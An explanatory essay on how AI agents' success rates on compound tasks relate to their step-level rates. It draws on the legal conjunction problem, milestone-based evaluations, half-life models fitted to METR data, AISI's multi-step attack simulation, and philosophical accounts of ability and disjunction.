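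If the haystack is split into 1,000 pieces, one of which contains the needle, the system has to find the needle in that piece and report nothing in the other 999. With an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, it gets through those 999 without a false alarm only about 37% of the time. If someone will check every hit anyway, a few false alarms don't matter, and the task is much easier.

Errors are also easier to fix in a batch than in a sequence of dependent steps. The company can recheck one payroll record and convert it again without touching the rest, but an agent that discovers at step nine that step two was wrong may have to redo everything in between.

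### The same ambiguity in court

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a threshold applies to each part or to the whole. In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to prove several elements, for example that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused an injury. The usual standard is "preponderance of the evidence", which many scholars interpret as a probability above 50%. If two independent elements each have a probability of 60%, each passes, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. With three such elements, it is 21.6%. Either way, the plaintiff would win only if the threshold applied to each element separately.

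The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this puzzle famous in 1977, and legal scholars call it the conjunction problem. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) traces it to a conflict between an "each element" condition and a "whole claim" condition. These correspond to the each-task and joint readings, with a threshold of 50% instead of 80%. The analogy is imperfect because a court assesses its confidence about one past event and can't rerun the accident 100 times to see how often both elements hold.

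Cohen concluded that ordinary probability theory is the wrong tool for trials. Others have tried to justify letting the plaintiff win. Charles Nesson, for example, argued that proving each element yields the most probable single story. If negligence has a probability of 70% and causation 60%, and the two are independent, then the probability is 42% that both are true, 28% that only negligence is, 18% that only causation is, and 12% that neither is. The plaintiff's story is more probable than each of the other three. Schwartz and Sober reply that the defendant needs to defeat only one element and so can add the probabilities of the three alternatives, which total 58%. This reply seems decisive, at least for success rates. If a system does both tasks in 42% of runs, "both" may well be the most common result, but the system still fails the compound task in most runs.

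Edward Cheng's more recent proposal has a similar problem. He would have courts compare the probability of the plaintiff's version with that of each alternative separately, instead of with a fixed 50% threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* reports Rafal Urbaniak's objection that the plain denial of the plaintiff's claim, taken as a single alternative, can be more probable than the claim. A. P. Dawid suggested measuring how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is, but Urbaniak shows that this support can also be lower for the combined claim than for its parts.

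Kevin Clermont proposed replacing the product of the elements' probabilities with their minimum, so that a case is as strong as its weakest element. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* discusses this MIN rule using elements at 70% and 60%, for which the rule gives 60% and the plaintiff wins. Applied to success rates, the MIN rule gives the upper Fréchet limit, the highest possible rate of success at both tasks. This is correct when every run that succeeds at the harder task also succeeds at the easier one, and too high otherwise. Schwartz and Sober similarly object that Clermont's argument in effect rounds the 70% up to certainty.

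Their own solution, which develops a suggestion by Dale Nance, treats proof of each element as necessary but not sufficient. The plaintiff has to establish the whole claim, and going through the elements is an "entailment check". "He arrived at the airport on time" can't be more probable than "he arrived at the airport", so a claim fails if anything it entails falls below the standard of proof. Passing the check doesn't show that the whole claim meets that standard.

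To check this against the law, they examined 92 sets of model jury instructions. Only 26 tell jurors to find for the claimant once each element meets the standard, while 58 are consistent with an entailment check. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes instructions whose wording they admit is ambiguous. They also concede that special verdict forms, on which jurors answer a separate question about each element, can favour the each-element rule.

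Schwartz and Sober also think the conflict arises less often than the usual arithmetic suggests, because the elements of a real case tend to make one another more probable. If the probability of fault given causation is 95%, causation needs a probability of only about 53% for the two together to exceed 50%. They add, following Richard Friedman, that lawyers can divide the same negligence claim into two, three or four elements without changing the evidence, so the division can't change the probability that the claim is true.

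Splitting "repair the bug" into "find the bug" and "change the code" leaves the repair just as hard but raises the average success rate per step. If a task has an overall success rate of 80%, the geometric mean of its step rates is about 89% when the evaluator divides it into two steps and about 98% when the evaluator divides it into ten. Each step's rate here is conditional on success in the earlier steps. A high rate per step may therefore only reflect how finely the evaluator divided the task.

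Courts may have reasons to keep the each-element rule anyway. Saul Levmore, for instance, defends it as compensation for the difficulty of getting several jurors to agree. An evaluator of a compound task has no comparable reason and, unlike a court, can run the whole task many times and count the successes. Component scores are still useful because they can rule out some joint rates. If the repair succeeds in only 60 of the first 100 combined runs, the joint rate in those runs can't be 80%, and the evaluator can know this without scoring the tests.

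## What experiments show when parts are used to predict the whole

Estimating a system's success rate from the parts of a task is most useful when the system rarely completes the whole task. If the success rate is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 10,000 runs on average to see one success. But if the task has four steps and the system succeeds at each 10% of the time, 100 runs of each step will produce about ten successes per step. Multiplying the four observed rates then gives a usable estimate, provided the product rule holds.

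### The milestone method

Google DeepMind used this idea in its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Its milestone method divides a task into milestones that the system must reach in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator fills in the earlier steps with a correct solution written by a person, then measures how often the system reaches that milestone. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of these rates.

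*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could complete often enough for a direct comparison. The tasks were puzzles, calculations and small programming jobs with two to eight milestones. The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone. Their one departure from DeepMind's procedure was to start each later milestone from one of the model's own successful runs up to that point.

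They scored the complete runs by two criteria. The strict one required the model to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order, and the other required only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Every milestone right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 2 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 18% | 20% | 25% |
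| Collatz sequence | 3 | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The estimates match the strict criterion quite well. They are about two percentage points too low on average, and only one measured rate falls outside the 97.5% confidence interval around its estimate. When runs are scored by the final answer, all ten estimates are too low, by about 14 points on average, and seven measured rates fall outside the interval. Two of those seven are outside by less than two points, which could be due to chance because each measured rate comes from only 100 runs. But chance can't explain an estimate of 39% for a task that the model completed 79% of the time.

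Because both criteria apply to the same runs, comparing them also shows where the error comes from. In the scavenger hunt, 46 runs got every milestone right and 79 got the final answer right, so 33 runs reached the answer despite a missing, wrong or out-of-order milestone. The multiplication gave a good estimate of the success rate for one route through the task, but the model could also succeed by other routes. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose highly sequential tasks, and they expect a larger error for work such as debugging a large codebase, where there may be several reasonable places to start.

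Their test used the model's own work in place of the human-written solutions that DeepMind used, so it couldn't detect errors those solutions might cause in the estimate. A clean solution could make the next milestone easier than in a real run, which would raise the estimate.

DeepMind's second method, expert best-of-N, was for tasks that a model couldn't complete even with milestones. At each step, a person looks through several possible next actions, sorted by the probability the model assigns them, and picks the first one likely to make progress. Picking the option in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the estimate halves at every step even when the model's first option is always good. For the repeated doubling task, which GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 96% of the time, the method gave 0.4%, roughly the result of eight halvings. Højmark and colleagues argue that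 recalibration can't fix this. Adding enough trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", makes its estimate arbitrarily low without making the task harder.

Both methods are now mostly of historical interest. Newer systems complete some long tasks often enough for evaluators to test them on the whole task, and recent work on milestones aims for less than an estimate of the success rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what an evaluator can conclude when every run at every milestone fails.

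The chance of finishing a task with several milestones depends heavily on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a task has four milestones, and a system gets 100 attempts in total, each with a 1% chance of passing the next milestone. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts, and the chance is about 1.8%. After ten failed runs at each of four milestones, an evaluator can therefore say with 97.5% confidence that the system has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but can say this for only 10 attempts if they erase none.

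Even this limited conclusion assumes that the system can't skip a milestone or find another route, an assumption that failed for Højmark and colleagues. It also assumes that the success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. It isn't enough for the measured and real rates to match on average. If a system succeeds at everything in 10% of deployments and at nothing in the rest, each of two milestones has a measured rate of 10%, but the system passes both in 10% of deployments, not the 1% predicted by multiplying the rates.

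### The half-life model of METR's data

The milestone method needs a list of steps, which nobody can write for many of METR's longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested using the length of the task instead. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate at a task that takes a person t minutes is then

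P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is METR's 50% time horizon under another name. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes succeeds at 79% of 20-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

The formula applies the product rule to very small steps. It gives the same answer for one 60-minute task as for six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Ord also uses it to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

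If the failure rate is constant, as the model assumes, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the estimates were. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons across its models. That whole range is below the predicted ratio, which suggests that reliability falls off faster on short tasks than it would with a constant failure rate.

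Ord's evidence for the fit was fairly informal. He drew his curves over METR's charts for six agents and found that they matched the data about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant, and he called for a proper statistical comparison. He also noticed that people didn't follow the pattern. They succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded at more than 20% of tasks that long.

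In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. What changed his mind was a new analysis of METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ = 1, this is the half-life model. A value below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, with every model significantly below 1, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. METR's ratios of a quarter to a sixth correspond to values of κ between about 0.82 and 0.63, which are also below 1.

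The choice of curve matters most at high thresholds, since all the curves look much alike near 50%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives about three seconds. Yet METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. So these data aren't enough to determine an agent's 99% horizon.

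The failure rate across a set of tasks can also fall without falling on any one of them. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. At one hour, it succeeds at 84% of the easier tasks and 6% of the harder ones, for an average of 45%. At two hours, the average is 36%, whereas a single constant rate across all tasks would have predicted 20%, the square of 45%. The agent seems to become more reliable after the first hour because its successes at two hours come almost entirely from the easier tasks.

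Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves the stronger claim that no METR-type or Weibull curve, however accurately measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In the example above, the chance that two runs at a one-hour task both succeed is 36%, the same as the chance that a single run at a two-hour task succeeds. The two figures agree whenever each task has a constant failure rate and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If failure rates change during a task, the single task that matches the two runs will be longer than two hours when the rates fall and shorter when they rise.

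This method gives no sign that failure rates fall during a task in METR's public data. In the older of two data releases, the results point to a rising rate for each of the five strongest models. The results from the newer release are less clear. They point to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao restricts the analysis to tasks with measured human times.

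These results need some caution because they come from a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, although he checked the proofs himself. The method assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. To draw conclusions about what happens within a task, Zhao must also assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR never gives an agent the same task at two lengths, so Zhao can't test this with its data. The apparent rise may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

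Ord's formula is still useful for estimating an agent's success rate on tasks somewhat longer or shorter than its 50% horizon. But it is weak evidence about the mechanism he proposed, in which a long task consists of many steps and one failure ends the run.

### Experiments that make the same task longer

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) varied the length of a single task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired many common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan, so any failure meant that it could not carry out simple instructions for long enough.

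With one word per turn, all but the smallest models from two open-weight families were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error, whereas a constant success rate of 99% per turn would have given 86%. The task combined looking up numbers and adding them, and models were far more accurate when they had to do only one of these. An evaluator who tested only the first turn, or each operation alone, would have badly overestimated how long these models could continue without an error.

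The success rate per turn fell as the task went on, and the researchers separated two causes by editing the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the record mattered by itself. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and more so as their share rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but no less affected by errors in it.

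Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, because a run has already failed by the time it contains an error for the model to imitate. But self-conditioning can badly distort an estimate based on average success rates per turn. Sinha and colleagues score each turn on whether the model updated its total correctly, even if the total was already wrong, so runs that already contain an error lower the average.

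Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of turns until its first error and 80% afterwards. It gets through 50 turns without an error about 61% of the time. Averaged over all runs, its success rate falls to 92% by turn 50, and multiplying the averages for all 50 turns gives about 8%. The correct calculation multiplies the success rates at each turn among runs with no earlier errors.

Earlier errors didn't lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length before answering. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' earlier reasoning is removed from the record, or because their training rewards succeeding at the task rather than producing a likely continuation of the text.

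They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's steps were independent and equally reliable, each would need a success rate of about 99.99%. But a long sum can be done in any order, so the model may not have worked through 2,176 successive steps.

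The task is much simpler than real work, and its strict scoring gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. But self-conditioning also appeared in more realistic tests of web shopping and household instructions, so it isn't specific to adding numbers. Still, a success rate measured at one length of this task poorly predicts the rate at another length, even though every step is of the same kind. Extrapolation will probably be harder when the steps are as different as repairing a bug and testing the repair.

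### Steps completed and runs completed

Evaluators who run the whole task can report how much of it the system completed as well as whether it finished. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports both for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take human experts about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. According to the news site The Decoder, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

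Opus 4.6 therefore completed half of the steps on average without finishing the task once. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average and finished 30% of its runs. A model that averages 22 of 32 steps could finish anywhere from 0% to 69% of its runs. It could stop at step 22 every time, or complete all 32 steps in 69% of runs and none in the others. The average number of steps therefore limits how high the share of finished runs can be, but it doesn't guarantee that any run finished unless it is above 31.

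One can also try to estimate the success rate per step from the share of runs finished. If all 32 steps were independent and equally reliable, finishing 30% of runs would take a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 60% would take about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step could therefore double the number of finished runs. These figures aren't measurements of any step, because AISI's finishing rates don't show how the failures were distributed across steps. The steps surely differ in difficulty, and an agent with a large token budget can retry a step before moving on.

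The average number of steps completed offers a rough check. If every step had a 96.3% success rate and each run ended at its first failure, runs would average about 18 steps overall, and unfinished runs about 12. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall, which implies about 18 in its seven unfinished runs. This could mean that it tended to get stuck at harder steps late in the task, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance or to estimate the finishing rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with true finishing rates from about 7% to 65%, or success rates of 92% to 99% per step.

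As with the bug repair, the success rate needed per step depends on how finely someone divides the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the same simulation, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If we again assume independence, finishing 30% of runs requires a success rate of about 87.5% per milestone, compared with 96.3% per step. The paper's data come from five runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. Both the step counts and the share of runs finished therefore apply to a model with a particular token budget.

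Robotics researchers report a similar gap between partial credit and complete success. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that controls a robot through 100 simulated household tasks. The system earned an average partial-credit score of 0.64 but fully completed the task in only 45% of runs. If a completed run earns full credit, the unfinished runs earned about a third of the credit on average. The system also completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once. Its performance could therefore be reported as 45%, 64% or 88%, but only 45% is the chance that it completes a randomly chosen task in a single run.

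The same project measured how often another try works after a failure, which calculations from component rates usually have to assume. The researchers tested recovery on a real robot making pour-over coffee, at two steps that involved handling the filter. When the robot tried again with the same control policy, it recovered in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. When an added component used the history of the failed attempt to adjust the next movement, the robot recovered in 94 and 82 trials, respectively.

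Those differences are large enough to change the estimate for a longer task. In the earlier example of ten independent steps at 80%, allowing one retry per step raised the success rate for the whole task to 66%, assuming retries also worked 80% of the time. If retries work 14% of the time, as at the first of the coffee robot's two steps, the whole-task rate is 15%. If they work 94% of the time, it is 89%.

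## Tasks with alternatives: does being able to do A or B mean being able to do either?

Suppose an evaluator tells a system to repair a bug (A) or write a test that detects it (B), accepts either one, and finds that the system succeeds in 80% of runs. It doesn't follow that the system can do at least one of the two jobs with an 80% success rate. Philosophers have argued about a closely related inference since the 1970s.

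The argument began with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. He can always pick a card that is red or black from a face-down pack, but if asked for a red card he can only guess, and the same goes for a black one. Kenny concluded that he has the ability to pick a red or black card, but not the ability to pick a red card or the ability to pick a black card. If he is right, ability does not distribute over disjunction, meaning that "can do A or B" does not imply "can do A, or can do B".

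This is surprising because the principle does hold for possibility. If a coin might land heads or tails, then it might land heads or it might land tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains why Kenny's cards are a problem for anyone who thinks ability is a kind of possibility. Suppose being able to do something means doing it in at least one possible situation of a suitable kind. If Kenny can pick a red or black card, there is such a situation in which he picks one. That card is either red or black, so either he can pick a red card or he can pick a black card. Kenny denied this conclusion, and so he also denied that ability is a kind of possibility.

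Other examples have the same structure. Willer's *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* describes Mary, who is skilled enough to hit a dartboard but not to choose which half she hits. Willer adds that the puzzle disappears if we talk about the dart instead of Mary. If the dart can hit the board, it can hit the top half or it can hit the bottom half. Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* divides the board into a million tiny regions. A player who never misses the board is sure to hit one of them, but it would be absurd for him to claim that there is a particular region he can hit.

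Most tasks can be done in more than one way. For example, a system can repair a bug by writing any of thousands of slightly different patches, and it may repair the bug in 80% of runs without writing any one patch in more than 1% of them.

### An action that reliably brings the result about

In 1988, the philosopher Mark Brown showed how to keep the possible situations and still block the inference. He paired each action open to an agent with the set of situations it could lead to. On his analysis, the agent can bring about a result if there is at least one available action for which the result holds in every situation in the set.

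If Kenny takes the top card, it could be red or black. He holds a red or black card in every possible situation, so he can pick a red or black card. But he holds a red card in only some of those situations and a black card in the rest, and the same is true of any other card he might take, so he can pick neither colour at will. The proof for possibility worked because it concerned a single situation, in which the card had to be one colour or the other. It fails for Brown's condition, which covers a set of situations, because the card's colour can differ between them.

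Evaluators rarely need success in every situation, so they can relax Brown's condition and require only an available action that brings about the result with a probability of at least t. Whichever card Kenny takes, it has a 50% chance of being red, a 50% chance of being black, and a 100% chance of being one or the other. At a threshold of 80%, the either-outcome reading is true and the some-task reading is false, as with the earlier system that repaired the bug in 55% of runs and wrote a working test in 50%. At 50%, both readings are true of the cards.

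Brown's analysis blocks the inference only if the available actions exclude taking a particular card that happens to be red. Someone who could see through the backs of the cards might say that taking the fourth card is sure to produce a red one, and that Kenny is free to take it. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, accepts that in one sense a person facing such a pack can certainly draw a red card, because all she has to do is reach for one.

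The same restriction matters for language models because a model can output any text, including a correct repair for every bug that has one. If every possible output counted as an available action, every model could repair every such bug, even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random. An action should therefore count as available only if the system or its user can select it without already knowing the repair.

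### Two senses of "can"

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and Possibility*, treats the problem as an ambiguity. Suppose Cyril doesn't know the first ten digits of pi. He can recite them in the sense that he can say the words "three", "one", "four" and so on, but not in the sense that requires knowing which words to say. Schwarz calls the first sense "effective" and the second "transparent". Only effective ability obeys distribution over disjunction. Kenny can effectively pick a red card, by reaching for one, but not transparently.

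Effective abilities are easy to have. In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz maintains that he has the effective ability to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, because he only has to move the pieces in a certain way. Cases that involve chance trouble him more. His account suggests that a program that prints truly random strings can translate *War and Peace* into English, but he isn't sure that this is right.

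Effective ability therefore doesn't imply any particular success rate, and a claim of success at 80% requires more than effective ability. The random program falls below any ordinary threshold, whether or not we say it "can" do the task. But the effective sense still matters when a user can supply the missing knowledge. A system that carries out any repair someone describes to it is useful to an expert who already knows the repair, but much less useful to a customer who knows only that their software crashes.

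On Willer's account of "can", an action is available to someone only if they understand well enough how to achieve the outcome. He suggests that speakers tend to credit people with this understanding when they would have a good chance of succeeding if they tried. This is close to a threshold claim about attempts, with "a good chance" in place of 80%. If Mary hits the board in 96% of throws, and hits each half in 48% of the throws she aims at it, then at an 80% threshold she can hit the board but neither half.

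Loets, in *Inexact Ability*, suggests instead that people often hear "can" as "can intentionally". This would explain why we deny that Mary can hit the top half even though she often does. If a system that was asked for a test repairs the bug by accident, an evaluator who counts outcomes will record a success at A, but one who follows Loets's reading will not.

Loets also doubts that Kenny's argument is as clear as it looks. She finds "I'm able to hit the top or hit the bottom" much less obvious on its own than "I'm able to hit the board", and suspects that people accept it only because they have inferred it from the claim about the board. Success rates don't depend on this intuition, because every throw that hits the board hits the top or the bottom, so the two rates must be equal.

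### When "or" offers a choice

Some claims about ability seem to support a stronger inference than the one Kenny rejected. Most people who hear that Betty can balance a fishing rod on her nose or on her chin will conclude that she can do each, which is called the free choice reading.

According to a common explanation, listeners reach this conclusion by asking why the speaker didn't say only "on her nose". Either Betty can't do that, or she can, but mentioning only her nose would have wrongly suggested that she can't use her chin. So if she can use her nose, she can also use her chin. By the same reasoning, if she can use her chin, she can also use her nose. She can therefore do both or neither. Since the speaker has said that she can do one or the other, she can do both.

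Nouwen noticed that the last step relies on distribution over disjunction. If someone can have the ability to do A or B without having either ability, as Kenny claimed, then the listener can't rule out that the person has neither. The free choice reading should then never arise for abilities, but it does for Betty.

Nouwen's explanation starts from the observation that a poor darts player may hit the bullseye by accident, but nobody keeps a fishing rod upright on their nose by accident. Any way of trying to balance the rod either reliably works or reliably fails. When that is true of both alternatives, distribution over disjunction holds even on Brown's analysis. An action that reliably achieves A or B can't reliably fail at both, so it must reliably achieve at least one.

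A version of this argument works for success rates. Suppose we know that a system's success rate at each of two alternatives is either at least 80% or at most 5%. If it completes at least one alternative in more than 10% of runs, then at least one of the rates must be 80% or higher, because two rates of at most 5% add up to at most 10%. But AI systems often have success rates in between. The GPT-5 agent in METR's data had mixed results on about a third of the tasks in one range of lengths, so an evaluator can't assume that a system either reliably succeeds or reliably fails.

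However, the absence of accidental success doesn't explain when people hear a free choice. Nobody walks or talks by accident, yet Nouwen finds no free choice reading for walking and talking, only for variations of one ability, and he admits that he can't explain why. Willer objects that context can easily produce the free choice reading for quite different abilities. If someone asks why they should hire Betty for a party and hears that she can balance a fishing rod on her nose or juggle four hot potatoes, they will expect her to be able to do both. Nouwen accepts a similar example but attributes it to a different sense of "can".

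Willer's point seems more important for a product description. A buyer will normally read "The system can repair bugs or write tests at 80%" as a description of what they could use it for, so they will expect 80% on whichever job they request. If the figure comes from runs in which the system chose the job, the buyer may be badly disappointed.

*Agential Free Choice* (Fusco 2020) makes the free choice reading part of what the sentence means, which naturally explains another puzzle that Kenny raised. In Fusco's example, Otto can touch his toes, but it doesn't seem to follow that he can touch his toes or hit a bullseye at 500 paces. If it did follow, then on the free choice reading, the ability to do one thing would imply the ability to do anything else.

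A high success rate on "A or B" does not imply a high success rate on each. A system that repairs a bug in 80% of runs also "repairs the bug or rewrites the operating system" in at least 80% of runs, even if it has never rewritten an operating system. The claim is true, but anyone who takes it to mean that the system can do either task will be misled.

### Whether a lucky success shows ability

Fusco agrees with Kenny that lucky success isn't enough for ability. Someone about to flip a fair coin might claim that they can make it land heads or they can make it land tails, but that they have no idea which. Fusco finds this claim strange and thinks they should admit that they can't do either, although the coin might land either way.

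Mandelkern defends the opposite view, that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. His evidence comes from judgments about probability. Susie is a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. It is natural to say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it on her throw at 3 pm. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because we know that Susie has no real control over where the dart lands.

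Mandelkern argues that people who give this answer are not confusing "can" with "will". In his example, a basketball player named Ginger makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of being sent on to take one. The chance that she *will* make the shot is 2%, but the chance that she *can* make it is 10%. In simple cases like this, the chance that someone can do a thing equals the chance that they do it if they try.

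On this view, Kenny was wrong about the cards. There is a 50% chance that he can draw a red card and a 50% chance that he can draw a black one. He has one of these abilities, but nobody knows which, so we hesitate to say that he has either. Ability therefore still distributes over disjunction, meaning that if he can draw a red or black card, then he can draw a red one or he can draw a black one.

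The evidence is fairly thin, since it consists mostly of Mandelkern's own intuitions and informal polling. His argument also applies only to specific abilities, such as hitting the bullseye on one particular throw. He thinks everyone will agree that a single success doesn't show a general ability to hit bullseyes. Evaluation reports usually make general claims, so even on his view, one successful repair in 100 runs doesn't justify saying the system can repair bugs.

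Boylan thinks the tense of an ability claim matters. After a lucky bullseye, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. Before the throw, "I can hit the bullseye" is a much stronger claim. This difference could easily mislead readers of an evaluation. "The model was able to repair the bug" may describe one lucky run, but "the model can repair the bug" sounds like a prediction about the next run.

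An evaluator can make a threshold claim without settling this dispute. Kenny and Mandelkern disagree about whether ability distributes over disjunction, but on both views the probabilities are 50% for red, 50% for black and 100% for one or the other. Even if one of two ability claims is certain to be true, neither needs to have a probability of 80%. Distribution could therefore hold for "can" and still fail for "can at 80%".

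### Ability as a proportion of successes

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) proposes an account of ability that is close to a threshold claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, someone has the ability to do A if they do A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do A. An evaluator who sets that proportion at 80% and samples the situations through repeated runs is measuring something very similar.

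Jaster's definition also explains why some of the threshold claims about A, B and "A or B" can be true while others are false. Each claim concerns a different set of situations. Kenny succeeds in all the situations in which he intends to pick a red or black card, but in only half of those in which he intends to pick a red one. We can't work out either proportion from the other without knowing more about how he picks.

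For the agentive abilities in Jaster's definition, the instruction in the prompt can take the place of the intention, since it is debatable whether a language model intends anything. Other accounts of ability don't require an agent. Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, points out that we say steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. He proposes that being able to do something requires a state that, in suitable background conditions, is enough to cause the result. A good darts player's intention to throw is enough to cause a hit on the board, but for a player who can't aim, it isn't enough to cause a hit on the top half. Replacing "enough to cause" with "causes in at least 80% of runs" again gives a threshold claim.

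### What 80% on "A or B" guarantees

When an evaluator scores both alternatives in every run, the either-outcome rate has simple limits:

max{P(A), P(B)} ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min{1, P(A) + P(B)}.

The lower limit is the last step in the earlier chain of readings. The rate can't exceed P(A) + P(B), because that sum counts every successful run at least once. The sum can exceed 100% when some runs complete both alternatives, so the upper limit is capped at 100%.

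If P(A or B) is 80%, then P(A) + P(B) must be at least 80%, so the higher of the two rates must be at least 40%. Nothing more follows from the 80% alone. Either alternative could have the higher rate, and the other rate could be zero. With n alternatives, the highest rate must be at least 80% divided by n.

| Number of alternatives | Lowest possible rate for the best alternative | Rate for each if they are independent and equally likely to succeed |
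|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 16% | 28% |
| 10 | 8% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

A long list of alternatives can therefore make a weak system look reliable. So can repeated runs of one task, since ten independent runs with a 15% success rate include at least one success about 80% of the time.

The guarantee of 40% is easy to reach, because a system that is free to do either job will often do only one. If no run contains two successes, the rate of succeeding at either job is exactly the sum of the rates for each. A system that repairs the bug in 40% of runs and writes a working test in another 40% therefore reaches 80% overall.

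Those 40% rates, however, are shares of all the runs, including those in which the system attempted the other job. They don't show how often the system would succeed if someone asked for a repair every time. It might attempt the repair in only half the runs and succeed in 80% of those. To find out, the evaluator has to ask for a repair in every run.

### Assigned and chosen alternatives

An evaluator can run three evaluations, one that assigns A in every run, one that assigns B in every run, and one that lets the system choose. To claim that the system does at least one of the tasks when assigned it, the evaluator needs a good result in one of the first two evaluations. To claim that it will do whichever task is requested, the evaluator needs good results in both. A customer who would be equally happy with a repair or a test can rely on the third evaluation, provided their own prompt also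 leaves the choice open.

Suppose the evaluator makes 100 free runs, each with a different bug. The system tries to repair the bug in 90 runs and succeeds in 81. In the other ten, it tries to write a test and succeeds in four. Its overall success rate is 85%, which meets the 80% threshold for the either-outcome claim in these runs. But 81 of the 85 successes are repairs, so the overall rate is very weak evidence of how well the system writes tests.

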